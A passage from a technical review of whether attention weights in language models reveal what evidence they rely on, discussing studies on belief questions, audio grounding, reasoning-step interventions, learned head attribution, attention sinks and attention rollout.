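A passage can be relevant to one question and a distraction from another. In the clearest case, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* asked models "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" about false claims. The right answer is always yes, because the user has just stated the belief. On average, each of the ten models attended more to the claim when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

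The models' written reasoning suggests why. In one prompt, the user supposed that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. The question was only whether the user believed this, but Gemma 3 12B pointed out that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and then answered no. In a sample of 9,000 chains of thought, about 43% checked the facts in this way. When the claim was false, those chains led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others.

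Harder questions might have caused both more fact-checking and more errors, so the researchers also varied the instructions. For "believe" and three similar expressions, telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models could therefore confirm what someone believed, but often checked the claim instead. A model that is checking a claim would be expected to attend heavily to it, because checking requires close examination of the content, while confirming a belief mainly requires seeing that the two sentences match.

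To test whether this attention caused the errors, the researchers reduced it. While a model wrote its answer, they added a negative number to the attention scores that the answer's tokens gave to the claim. A value of −2, for example, cuts the weight on each token of the claim to about 14% of its former size before the softmax rescales all the weights. They chose the value for each model on 50 questions and tested it on others. These are the results for five of the ten models. The attention shares are for false claims, and accuracy is the average over true and false ones:

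| Model | Share on the claim, right answers | Share on the claim, wrong answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 2.2% | 73.9% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.4% | 7.1% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 3.8% | 7.1% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.5% | 2.4% | 97.4% | 98.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B improved by 8.5 points. Its accuracy at judging whether the claims were true fell by only about one point, so the gain didn't come just from saying yes more often. No other model gained more than a point. Gemma 3 27B had little room to improve, but Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had plenty, along with the largest relative difference in attention between right and wrong answers. So a strong association between attention and errors didn't predict that changing the attention would help.

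The intervention may have missed much of the relevant attention. It applied only to tokens of the answer, while the researchers had measured the shares at the last token of the prompt. That token and the rest of the prompt could still attend to the claim and pass on its contents. The Qwen 3.5 models also have linear-attention layers, which this change to attention scores would probably not reach. The test is therefore good evidence that attention to the claim has a causal role in one model, but only weak evidence that it has none in the others.

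In other situations, the user needs the model to check the claim. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, took false claims that models corrected when shown them alone and embedded the same claims in routine writing tasks. Eight models then left between 19% and 90% of them uncorrected, though they were partly following instructions, since the tasks discouraged unrequested comments. The researchers also measured attention in Qwen3.5-9B for 134 claims that it corrected in one setting but not the other. When the model left a claim uncorrected, its attention to the claim was about 0.6 times as high in the early layers as when it corrected the claim, but 2 to 2.3 times as high in the late layers.

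The longer prompts could explain the early drop, since more tokens share the same total attention, but they could not explain the late rise. Averaging over all layers might show no difference, and looking only at late layers would link high attention to failure. To interpret an attention share, one therefore needs to know what the task requires and which layers the share comes from.

### Finding the evidence and interpreting it

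Attention to evidence is at best an indirect sign that a model relies on it. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured reliance more directly in models that answer questions about sound. They built ten-second clips from recordings of single sounds, so they knew exactly when each sound occurred. They asked the models whether a sound was present, how often it occurred, or which of two sounds came first.

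For each question, they silenced the clip in half-second windows, in several random orders, and recorded how each step changed the model's preference between yes and no. The average change gives each window a Shapley value, its share of the credit for the answer. They call an answer grounded if the sound in question received more credit per second than the clip as a whole. These are the results for the five models, with accuracy measured on the unaltered clips:

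| Model | Accuracy | All answers that were grounded | Wrong answers that were grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 55.0% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 63.0% | 71.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 67.8% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| Kimi-Audio | 69.3% | 69.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 78.4% | 72.4% | 72.5% |

At least two-thirds of each model's wrong answers depended on the right part of the audio clip. For example, a model asked whether a dog barked before a door slammed can respond to both sounds and still get their order wrong. In 24% to 39% of all cases, the answer depended on the right part of the clip, but the target sound pushed the model toward the wrong answer.

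The criterion for grounding is lenient, because randomly assigned credit would often meet it. The estimates for single questions are also noisy, because the researchers used only about five random orders for each. Neither problem affects the comparison between the columns much. Wrong answers were grounded almost as often as answers in general, and the most accurate model relied on the target sound no more often than the least accurate one.

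A further test supports the view that the models mainly have trouble interpreting the evidence. Morais and colleagues altered the clips so that the correct answer changed, for example by reversing the order of two sounds. The models changed their answers accordingly in only 23% to 46% of these cases. A model can therefore answer wrongly even when an intervention confirms that it relies on the right evidence.

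How often a model fails to find evidence, rather than failing to interpret it, depends on the task. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) reports on a system in which language models choose which paragraphs to read before they answer. Of the system's 6,000 answers, 2,758 didn't match the reference. It had read every necessary paragraph for 1,510 of these and had missed at least one, usually only one, for the other 1,248. The 1,510 include some correct answers that the scoring rejected because they were worded differently. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the system had missed evidence in 37% of the errors on HotpotQA but in under 8% on 2Wiki, another set of questions that require several facts.

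Reading a paragraph here only means that it entered the model's input, so in some of the 1,510 errors the model may have hardly attended to a paragraph it was given. The record of what the system read can't separate these cases from errors of interpretation, but attention weights could help.

### Which errors attention could catch

Defenders of attention as a signal can reply that a modest correlation is still useful for deciding which answers a person should check first. Of the 200 puzzle answers in *Mind's Eye*, 113 were wrong, so 50 answers picked at random would contain about 28 errors. With a correlation of 0.34 and the same bell curves as before, the 50 answers with the least attention to the correct option would contain about 39 errors. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70.

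That score can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct option. A checker could instead measure how far the chosen option leads the others. This lead averaged 0.08 when the model was right, whereas the chosen option led the correct one by only 0.01 when the model was wrong. The study doesn't test the lead as a predictor, and counting the other wrong options might narrow the gap between these two figures.

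*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) offers some support for using attention as a check. It measured how far each head's attention diverged from a reference pattern, and found that right and wrong answers differed mainly in the extreme values. A check that flags only answers with extreme values might therefore capture most of the useful signal without sending every answer to a reviewer. No single head stood out in all three models, so each model would need its own calibration.

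Attention is best suited to catching errors in which the model overlooks something. If a question about a contract depends on two clauses and the model hardly attends to one of them when answering, a reviewer has good reason to look again. But the reviewer must know which clauses matter and check each one separately, because strong attention to the first could hide neglect of the second. Attention might also catch a model that builds on a misleading detail, as in the study by Tong and colleagues, or one that checks a claim when it should only confirm a belief. In both cases, someone must first establish what normal attention looks like for that task and model.

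Errors of interpretation are much harder to catch, because a model can attend to the right place and still misread a digit, reverse an order or apply the wrong rule. The EASE-trained model that gave 54° instead of 27° had identified the relevant parts of the diagram. Measuring reliance instead of attention doesn't solve this. In TRACE, a reviewer who checked only the ungrounded answers would miss at least two-thirds of each model's errors, and the error rate among the answers they checked would be barely higher than in a random sample.

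## Whether attention weights agree with intervention tests

If attention weights show what a model relied on, removing or altering the sentences that receive the most attention should change the output the most. Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that this was only loosely true of small text classifiers. The comparison is harder for models that write out long reasoning, because researchers have several ways to test a reasoning step and the results often disagree.

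### What each intervention measures

Suppose a model writes "so each box holds 12 eggs" while solving a word problem and uses the number later. Researchers can test how much that sentence matters in three ways:

- **Deletion** removes the sentence, leaves the rest of the text alone and measures how much less likely the later text becomes.
- **Resampling** returns to the point where the sentence began, has the model write a different one and lets it continue to a new answer. The measure is how much the answers change.
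- **Attention blocking** keeps the sentence but sets the scores that later tokens give it to minus infinity, so that its weights are zero.

Researchers can also remove an attention head's output and measure the loss in accuracy. This tests a part of the model rather than a sentence in the text.

Deletion and blocking both keep the later text fixed. If the model repeated the number 12 a few lines down, removing the original may have little effect because the copy is still there. Resampling also regenerates the later text, so its result includes the effect of not writing the copy.

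Blocking attention to a sentence in every head of every layer is almost the same as deleting the sentence, because information moves between tokens only through attention in a plain transformer. The difference is that deletion shifts later tokens to earlier positions. Blocking therefore tests whether the sentence matters without using the size of the attention weights.

### Thought Anchors

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applied these tests to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The paper used one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

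For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. From the second group, they used only continuations in which the new sentence had a different meaning. The original sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions of final answers. In the most important sentences, which they call thought anchors, the model was usually planning or reconsidering and seldom calculating.

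In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in four bits and its leading zero doesn't count. Continuations reached the correct answer much more often after a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer immediately after that sentence would have missed the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

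The researchers then compared resampling with attention blocking by using each method to measure how much the earlier sentence in every pair affected the later one. The rank correlation between the two methods averaged 0.20 and was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. For sentences fewer than five apart, the average rose to 0.34. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the methods agree on which of two sentence pairs has the larger effect about 57% of the time overall and about 62% of the time for the closer sentences, compared with 50% by chance.

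This result is a comparison of two interventions, so it doesn't show that attention weights agree with either. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects. They don't report how well two runs of resampling agree, which would show how much of the disagreement between the interventions is noise.

They also tested the weights themselves. In some heads, which they call receiver heads, many later sentences attend to the same few earlier sentences. The researchers averaged the attention each sentence received in the 64 heads with the most concentrated attention, ignoring attention from the nearest sentences. This average had a correlation of 0.22 with the sentence's effect on later sentences under resampling and 0.19 under blocking.

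Attention thus agreed with each intervention about as well as the interventions agreed with each other. But the comparison somewhat favors attention, because the 0.20 is for individual pairs of sentences, while the attention figures use one average per sentence, which removes noise. A sentence's position also affects its attention score, because attention to later sentences is divided among more text, but those sentences are closer to the ones that attend to them. The researchers looked for signs that position had distorted their findings and found none, but they did not fully correct for it.

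### The same test on legal reasoning

In a five-day training project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz repeated the experiment on criminal cases. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 92 cases with ambiguous evidence, and the models had to reason to a verdict of guilty or innocent. The most important sentences usually recalled facts of the case, whereas in mathematics they had usually been plans or second thoughts.

The average attention a sentence received had a correlation of only 0.23 with its importance under resampling. Recent sentences received a lot of attention whether or not they mattered, and most thought anchors received less than average. The sentence that gave the verdict didn't attend especially to the anchors either, except in a few hand-picked examples.

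The correlation may be weak partly because the sample was small. The attention analysis appears to use a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which the project tested on five cases with ten continuations each. With only ten continuations, the estimated share of guilty verdicts has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, and importance estimates this noisy would weaken any correlation.

JeaniceK and colleagues also found little overlap between the sentences that different interventions marked as important. They contrast this with the original study's correlations, which they describe as high but which averaged only 0.20. They ran resampling and deletion on different models, so some disagreement is unsurprising.

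### Heads that predict and heads that matter

To find out whether receiver heads affect the model's reasoning, Bogdan and colleagues disabled them and compared the result with disabling other heads in the same layers. The model has 1,920 heads and solved 64.1% of the attempts at 32 problems when all of them were working:

| Heads disabled | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
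|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads made no significant difference, whether they were receiver heads or other heads. When 512 heads were disabled, more than a quarter of the model's total, losing receiver heads did significantly more harm than losing others. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more, but this doesn't show that the sentences they attend to are important, because a head could be essential for how it handles every sentence.

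*COMPASS* shows why a head may carry information about correctness but have no useful influence on the answer. The researchers recorded each head's output at the end of a prompt and found the direction in which outputs before correct answers differed from those before incorrect ones. They could then shift a head's output in that direction while the model answered.

An earlier method pushes the heads whose outputs best predict the property of interest. This lowered accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and mathematics benchmark in the COMPASS experiments. COMPASS instead chooses heads by how much pushing them should raise the probability of words that tend to begin correct answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, pushing eight such heads raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%. Pushing eight random heads from the same layers, each with its own correctness direction,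 gave only 41.1%.

The chosen heads seem to control mainly whether the model reasons, and less how well it reasons. The prompt asked for an answer without any working, but after the intervention the model tended to open with "To" and write a short derivation. The experiment changed head outputs, not attention weights, but it still supports the caution from the Java experiments by Katzy and colleagues, where a head's value as a predictor didn't show whether it helped the model.

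### What happens when researchers move attention

Another way to test attention is to change the weights and see whether the model does better. In the tests by Dangal and Shakya described earlier, boosting attention to function words, such as articles and prepositions, did not consistently help. In OPT-1.3B, the boost improved predictions by up to 2.8 percentage points within 30 tokens but worsened them by up to 1.5 points at longer distances.

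The intervention may have been weaker than intended. The largest constant added to the scores was 2, which multiplies each boosted weight by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales the weights. The average weight rose by less than a quarter, so the rescaling or changes in later layers must have cancelled most of the increase.

Inserting new commas between content words lowered the probability that GPT-2 gave the correct word less than inserting random words did. At a distance of 80 tokens, the drop was 0.007 for commas and 0.029 for random words. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a new comma gives the model another position at which to gather information, whereas boosting an existing token adds no new information. However, the random words were also inserted at random positions, so the difference may be due to the commas' placement rather than the commas themselves.

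They also conclude that the rate at which attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts. But in their strongest comparison, attention faded more slowly in OPT-1.3B than in Llama-3.2-1B, and OPT was also better at picking out a name from 80 tokens back, with a success rate of 84% against 58.5%. This suggests a link, although two models are too few to establish one.

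Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, found that adding structural information to the examples in a prompt activates some attention heads whose patterns match logical operators. They report that reweighting the attention scores in those heads improved logical reasoning across several benchmarks and models.

*Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Tian and Zhang, 2025) introduced Atar, which has a model alternate between writing a step of a plan and carrying it out. While the model carries out a step, Atar steers it toward the original question and that step, more strongly when the model is less confident. The largest gain over ordinary chain of thought was 15.39 points, for Llama-3.2-3B on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

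Some of Atar's effect comes from the planning format, so the researchers also tested that format without steering. These are some of their results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary chain of thought | Planning format only | Planning format with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 43.4 | 47.6 | 50.2 |
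| Llama-3.1-8B, BIG-Bench Hard | 49.5 | 52.8 | 58.5 |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 84.5 | 78.8 | 88.0 |
| Phi-4-mini, MATH-500 | 61.2 | 55.4 | 62.6 |
| Phi-4-mini, BIG-Bench Hard | 60.5 | 57.4 | 62.4 |

Steering added about 3 to 9 points in these comparisons, but for Phi-4-mini, more than half of that gain only made up for points lost to the planning format.

Despite Atar's name, these gains don't show what happens when attention weights change, because Zhang and colleagues say their main steering tool adjusts next-token probabilities to emphasise the chosen text. They also tested a tool that reweights attention heads, on an older Llama model. It beat ordinary chain of thought by 2.0 to 2.8 points on three benchmarks, but they don't report results for the planning format alone on that model, so how much the reweighting contributed is unknown.

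The failures and successes are compatible. Extra attention to a token helps only if the token holds information the model needs and the head passes that information on. The original question usually holds such information, but many function words don't. Dangal and Shakya also applied the same boost in every head, whereas Nguyen and colleagues changed only selected heads. The studies measured different outcomes too, with one testing word prediction in encyclopedia articles and the others testing success on reasoning problems.

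A clear gain from steering would show only that the model does better with more emphasis on certain text, not that its ordinary attention weights faithfully record what it relies on. If steering fails, the weights may still be meaningful, since the same information may reach the answer by other routes, as in the test on false claims.

### Shuffling the reasoning

An answer may attend to the written reasoning because of what it says or merely because of where it is. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tried to separate the two by shuffling the sentences of the reasoning. They measured attention from the final answer token to the reasoning in each layer, and compared how far it dropped with the real and the shuffled text. They don't define this drop precisely. A large gap between the two is supposed to mean that the model attends to content, and a small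 one that it attends to position. The gaps, in percentage points, come from 50 examples per task:

| Model | Sentiment | Common sense | Science | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 19 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

The two larger models responded more to shuffling than the smallest one. Basu and Chakraborty classify gaps of at least 7 points as "semantic" and smaller ones as "positional", and say this threshold follows a natural break in the results. The table has no such break, since it contains gaps of 5, 6, 7 and 8 points.

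The control is useful, but it tests sensitivity to order more than attention to content, because shuffled reasoning contains all the same sentences. A model that uses the content of every sentence regardless of order would show no gap, and the study would wrongly class its attention as positional.

The attention results also conflict with a deletion test in the same study, which counts how often removing one step changes the answer. Qwen3-0.6B had an attention gap of zero in mathematics, yet removing a step changed its answer for 55% of steps. For the R1 family, the attention gap was larger for sentiment than for mathematics, but deletion changed the answer far more often in mathematics (91–93% of steps) than in sentiment (36–40%). The deletion figures come from larger R1 models, so model size could explain part of this mismatch.

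### What interventions get wrong

When attention weights disagree with an intervention test, the test may be misleading. Bastings and Filippova object that blanking out words creates a strange input, which may itself change the output. The same objection applies to deleting a sentence or blocking attention to it, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem with attention blocking.

Basu and Chakraborty's results for OpenAI's o4-mini suggest that an unnatural test can mislead. When the model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, deleting one reasoning step changed its answer 88.3% of the time, which they take as a sign of genuine reasoning. But when they gave the model the review with just one of its own reasoning steps, it returned its original answer only 1.6% of the time, while guessing between the two options would match about half the time. Most likely, the model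 often gave no readable answer, and the scoring counted this as a change.

Redundancy causes the opposite error by making important facts look unimportant. In the legal cases, deleting a fact from the charges mainly affected the sentences that restated it. The later reasoning could still use those restatements, so a fair test would have to remove every copy of the fact at once.

Redundancy could explain why deleting a step changed only 0.1% of GPT-5.4's sentiment answers. If a model has two complete routes to an answer, deleting any one step leaves the other route intact, so the rate would be zero. In this test, the model always had a second route because the prompt still included the review. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation. They argue that if a model has k independent routes, one deletion can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so a rate of 0.1% would require 1,000 routes. This is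 a mistake, because the answer changes only if every route fails.

Shared wording can also look like logical dependence. In one legal case, a sentence strongly affected one that came 16 sentences later, but both contained "The prosecution says" and mentioned the threshold. The earlier phrase may have made the later wording easier for the model to predict.

Resampling avoids unnatural text, since the model writes the replacement itself. But when the context almost determines the next step, most replacements mean the same thing as the original, and few with a different meaning are left to compare. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates based on fewer than about ten different replacements are unreliable. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations, each of which may be thousands of tokens long.

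Deletion needs only one pass through the model for each sentence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which deletes a sentence and measures how much less likely each later sentence becomes. On GSM8K, it scored up to 15–30% better than attention blocking, depending on the model, at identifying the text that most affected the model's output. The scoring may favour deletion methods because it also perturbed the text and measured the effect. Even nearly identical interventions can rank sentences differently, depending on how researchers measure the change.

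### Learning which heads to trust

Instead of asking whether attention agrees with interventions on average, researchers can use interventions to learn which heads agree. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do this with a method called AT2. It divides the input into sources, such as sentences, and gives each one a score:

score = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θₘaₘ

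Here a₁ to aₘ are the attention weights that the source receives in the model's m heads, summed over source tokens and averaged over output tokens. The θ's are coefficients for how much to trust each head.

To learn the coefficients, AT2 deletes random sets of sources from many training examples and measures how much less likely the original output becomes. It then adjusts the coefficients so that the scores predict these effects. After training, AT2 can score sources in new text without more deletions.

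Suppose sentence A receives weights of 0.6 and 0.1 in two attention heads, and sentence B receives 0.2 and 0.7. A plain average ranks B first, with 0.45 against 0.35. If deletion tests show that the first head's weights predict the effect of removing a sentence much better than the second head's do, the heads might get coefficients of 1 and 0.1. The weighted sum then ranks A first, with 0.61 against 0.27.

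Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures to test the scores. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the output after deleting the k highest-scoring sources. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results of deleting random sets of sources. The team reports that AT2 did about as well as methods that perform many deletions for every new example, with a fraction of the computation, even for models where the plain average was quite inaccurate. When they used AT2 to remove unimportant passages from HotpotQA questions, the models' answers improved.

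Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, extended the idea to models that reason about images. They divided each image into regions, blocked attention to random sets of them and learned one coefficient per head. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 random sets each and took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor. These are the average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

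| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Top-5 drop | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Attention averaged over all heads | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Attention with learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores reach 0.31 rather than zero, presumably because blocking more regions lowers the probability more, whichever regions they are. Averaged attention is therefore only slightly better than chance here. The learned version uses the same attention weights as the plain average but matches a method that takes about 100 times as long, so much of the poor agreement between attention and interventions may come from treating all heads alike.

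The learned scores still estimate what an intervention would show, so they can have the same errors as the intervention. Deleting random sets of sources helps when a fact is repeated, because some sets include both copies. If each source has a 50% chance of deletion, both copies are deleted in a quarter of the trials. But the method adds up a separate score for each source, and a sum can't represent that either copy alone is enough.

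Kang and colleagues also trained their coefficients only on examples where the model's final answer was correct. Heads that reliably indicate what the model used in those examples may be less reliable when its reasoning goes wrong, which is when a reviewer would most need them.

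## How measurement choices change what an attention map shows

Anyone who summarises attention weights has to decide whether to include attention sinks, whether to account for the value vectors, whether to average over all heads and layers or pick a few, and whether to correct for the length of the text. These choices can determine which of two answers appears to draw more on the evidence, even though the model and its weights stay the same.

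### Why so much weight falls on one token

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to run language models on endless text with limited memory. When they kept the keys and values of only the most recent 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B's perplexity rose to 5,158. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perfect score is 1.) Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so having tokens in the first positions mattered much more than which tokens they were.

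One explanation for the high attention weight on the first tokens is that a head's weights must sum to 1, so any surplus weight has to go somewhere. The first tokens can receive it because every later token can attend to them.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested this idea by training small models with altered attention. In one version, each head had an extra key with a value vector fixed at zero, so weight on it added nothing to the head's output. This key received an average weight above 0.3 in 73% of heads, while the first token did so in none. The model predicted text as well as one without the extra key. Evidently, the first token had been absorbing surplus weight. In a second experiment, they replaced the softmax with a function whose weights don't have to sum to 1. The share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5% in a model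 with one billion parameters.

The sum rule forces surplus weight to go somewhere, but it doesn't explain why there is so much of it. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that a deep model needs many idle heads, because the tokens' vectors would grow more and more alike if every head in every layer mixed information between tokens. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token, whose value vector is very short. When the researchers removed the first token, changing one word (such as "greatest" to "best") altered the other tokens' vectors much more than before.

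Sinks also seem to be stronger in larger models. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that put an average of at least 0.8 of their weight on the first token rises from 46% with 8 billion parameters to 78% with 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues describe the second figure in their introduction as almost 80% of the attention, but it is a share of heads. If 78% of heads put at least 0.8 of their weight on the first token, that token is guaranteed only 63% of all attention.

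Leaving out the first token doesn't always remove the problem. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that found sinks on full stops and line breaks, which are common in written reasoning. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews studies that found sinks on uninformative patches in models that process images. Researchers can find such tokens by checking which ones attract heavy attention whatever the question.

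### Two answers, two rankings

Suppose a model gives two answers, and one head distributes its weight like this:

| | Sink | Evidence | Elsewhere | Evidence share | Evidence share without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 12% | 60% |
| Answer B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20% | 50% |

Answer B has the higher raw share of attention on the evidence, 0.20 against 0.12 for answer A. Excluding the sink and rescaling the remaining weights puts A ahead, with 60% (0.12 of 0.20) against 50% for B (0.20 of 0.40). Both calculations are correct. The raw share measures how much weight the evidence gets in the head's output, while the rescaled share measures how selective the head is among the tokens that carry content.

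Rescaling can make an idle head look selective. A head that puts 0.98 on the sink, 0.015 on the evidence and 0.005 elsewhere has a rescaled evidence share of 75%, although it contributes almost nothing. The raw share can also mislead, because it can rise simply when the sink's share falls. The choice may matter less in real data than in this example, as it did in *Mind's Eye*.

Reporting both shares lets readers see whether a study's conclusion depends on which one it uses. The study should also report how well the weight on the sink alone predicts correctness. If that weight predicts correctness as well as the evidence share does, the result may have little to do with evidence. Discarding the sink is risky, since *BOS Summary* also cites work arguing that the sink holds information about the whole input that affects what the model writes.

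### The distance-100 anomaly

A sink visibly distorted one result in the study by Dangal and Shakya. They measured the average weight that tokens put on the token a given number of positions earlier, and expressed it as a percentage drop from the weight at a distance of 5:

| Model | Drop at 80 tokens | Drop at 95 tokens | Drop at 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 91.0% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 87.3% | −266.8% |
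| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 80.5% | −157.5% |

In the last column, Llama appears to put 3.7 times as much weight on a token 100 positions back as on one 5 positions back. Dangal and Shakya attribute this to the sink, because at a distance of exactly 100 their sampling sometimes landed on the first token of the text. If the first token receives a weight of 0.5 and an ordinary token at that distance receives 0.0014, then 8% of the samples landing on the first token would be enough to produce the whole jump.

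The analysis excluded the distance of 100. Excluding the first token at every distance would be more thorough. The anomaly was easy to notice because the sampling concentrated it at one distance. Spread over many distances, the same weight would have looked like attention that fades slowly. Some of it may remain in the data, since the measured weights rise slightly between 80 and 95 tokens in all three models. Other early tokens might act as weaker sinks, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, where Llama-2 needed four initial tokens to recover fully.

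### Length and random variation

Attention shares tend to fall as texts get longer, which may explain part of the result in *Echoes as Anchors*. One remedy is to divide each share by what it would be if attention were spread evenly.

Comparing a token's share of attention with an even spread can reverse a trend. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models of about one million parameters on texts of 96 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 768. In the model with ordinary attention, the first token's share fell from 0.316 to 0.126 as the texts got longer. But relative to an even spread, that share rose from about 30 times as large to 97 times as large. The researchers conclude that the sink gets worse with length.

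Some of that rise is also arithmetic. Suppose a head always scores the first token the same amount above the others. By a rough calculation, the first token's share of attention would fall from 0.316 to about 0.08 over the same range, while its ratio to an even spread would double to about 60. A cleaner test compares right and wrong answers in texts of equal length, or moves the same evidence to different positions in one text.

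Rizwan and colleagues also found that chance has a large effect on sinks. Three training runs that differed only in their random seeds put 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405 of their attention on the first token. That left between 0.545 and 0.911 for all other tokens, so a difference between two models' raw evidence shares may mostly reflect their sinks. When the researchers trained the same design to predict only the final answer instead of every token, the share on the first token dropped to about 0.05 in all three runs. The models were right about as often as before (33.3% against 32.0%), although both figures are low for a task where naming any value from the text would be right 25% of the time.

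### Weights and value vectors

A large weight on a short value vector adds little to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring each token's contribution as

contribution = ‖a · f(x)‖

where a is the attention weight, f(x) is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix, and the bars stand for the length of the resulting vector.

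"Attention is Not Only a Weight" (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured each token's contribution in BERT by multiplying its attention weight by the length of the vector being weighted, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The marker that separates two paragraphs received large weights but contributed little, because heads that gave it a lot of weight tended to have short vectors for it. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for this marker and −0.06 for ordinary words. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, which the weights alone did not reveal.

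In the example of answers A and B, suppose the sink's vector is s times as long as the others. The evidence then makes up 0.12 / (0.20 + 0.80s) of the summed contributions for A and 0.20 / (0.40 + 0.60s) for B. These shares are equal when s is 1/11; A's is larger below that value and B's is larger above it. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than average, but finding out which answer has the larger share requires measuring s in the head concerned.

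Vector lengths can also overstate contributions, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, yet each counts as large. The measure covers only one layer, so it doesn't show what later layers do with the result.

### Mixing across layers

After the first layer, each token's vector already contains information from other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original words. A transformer adds the output of each attention step to the token's existing vector, so rollout assumes that half of the result comes from the token itself:

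A = 0.5 × attention weights + 0.5 × identity matrix

The identity matrix gives each token a weight of 1 on itself. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all layers together.

Suppose a model with two layers reads a text of two tokens. In the first layer, the second token puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on itself. In the second layer, it puts 0.1 on the first token and 0.9 on itself. Halving each weight and adding 0.5 to the token's weight on itself gives adjusted weights of (0.4, 0.6) and (0.05, 0.95). The first token's total share is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43, although the top layer's map shows only 0.1.

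Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that had to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They blanked out each word in turn, measured the effect on the prediction and compared the effects with each kind of attention score. Attention flow, a second method of theirs, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. These are the average rank correlations:

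| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

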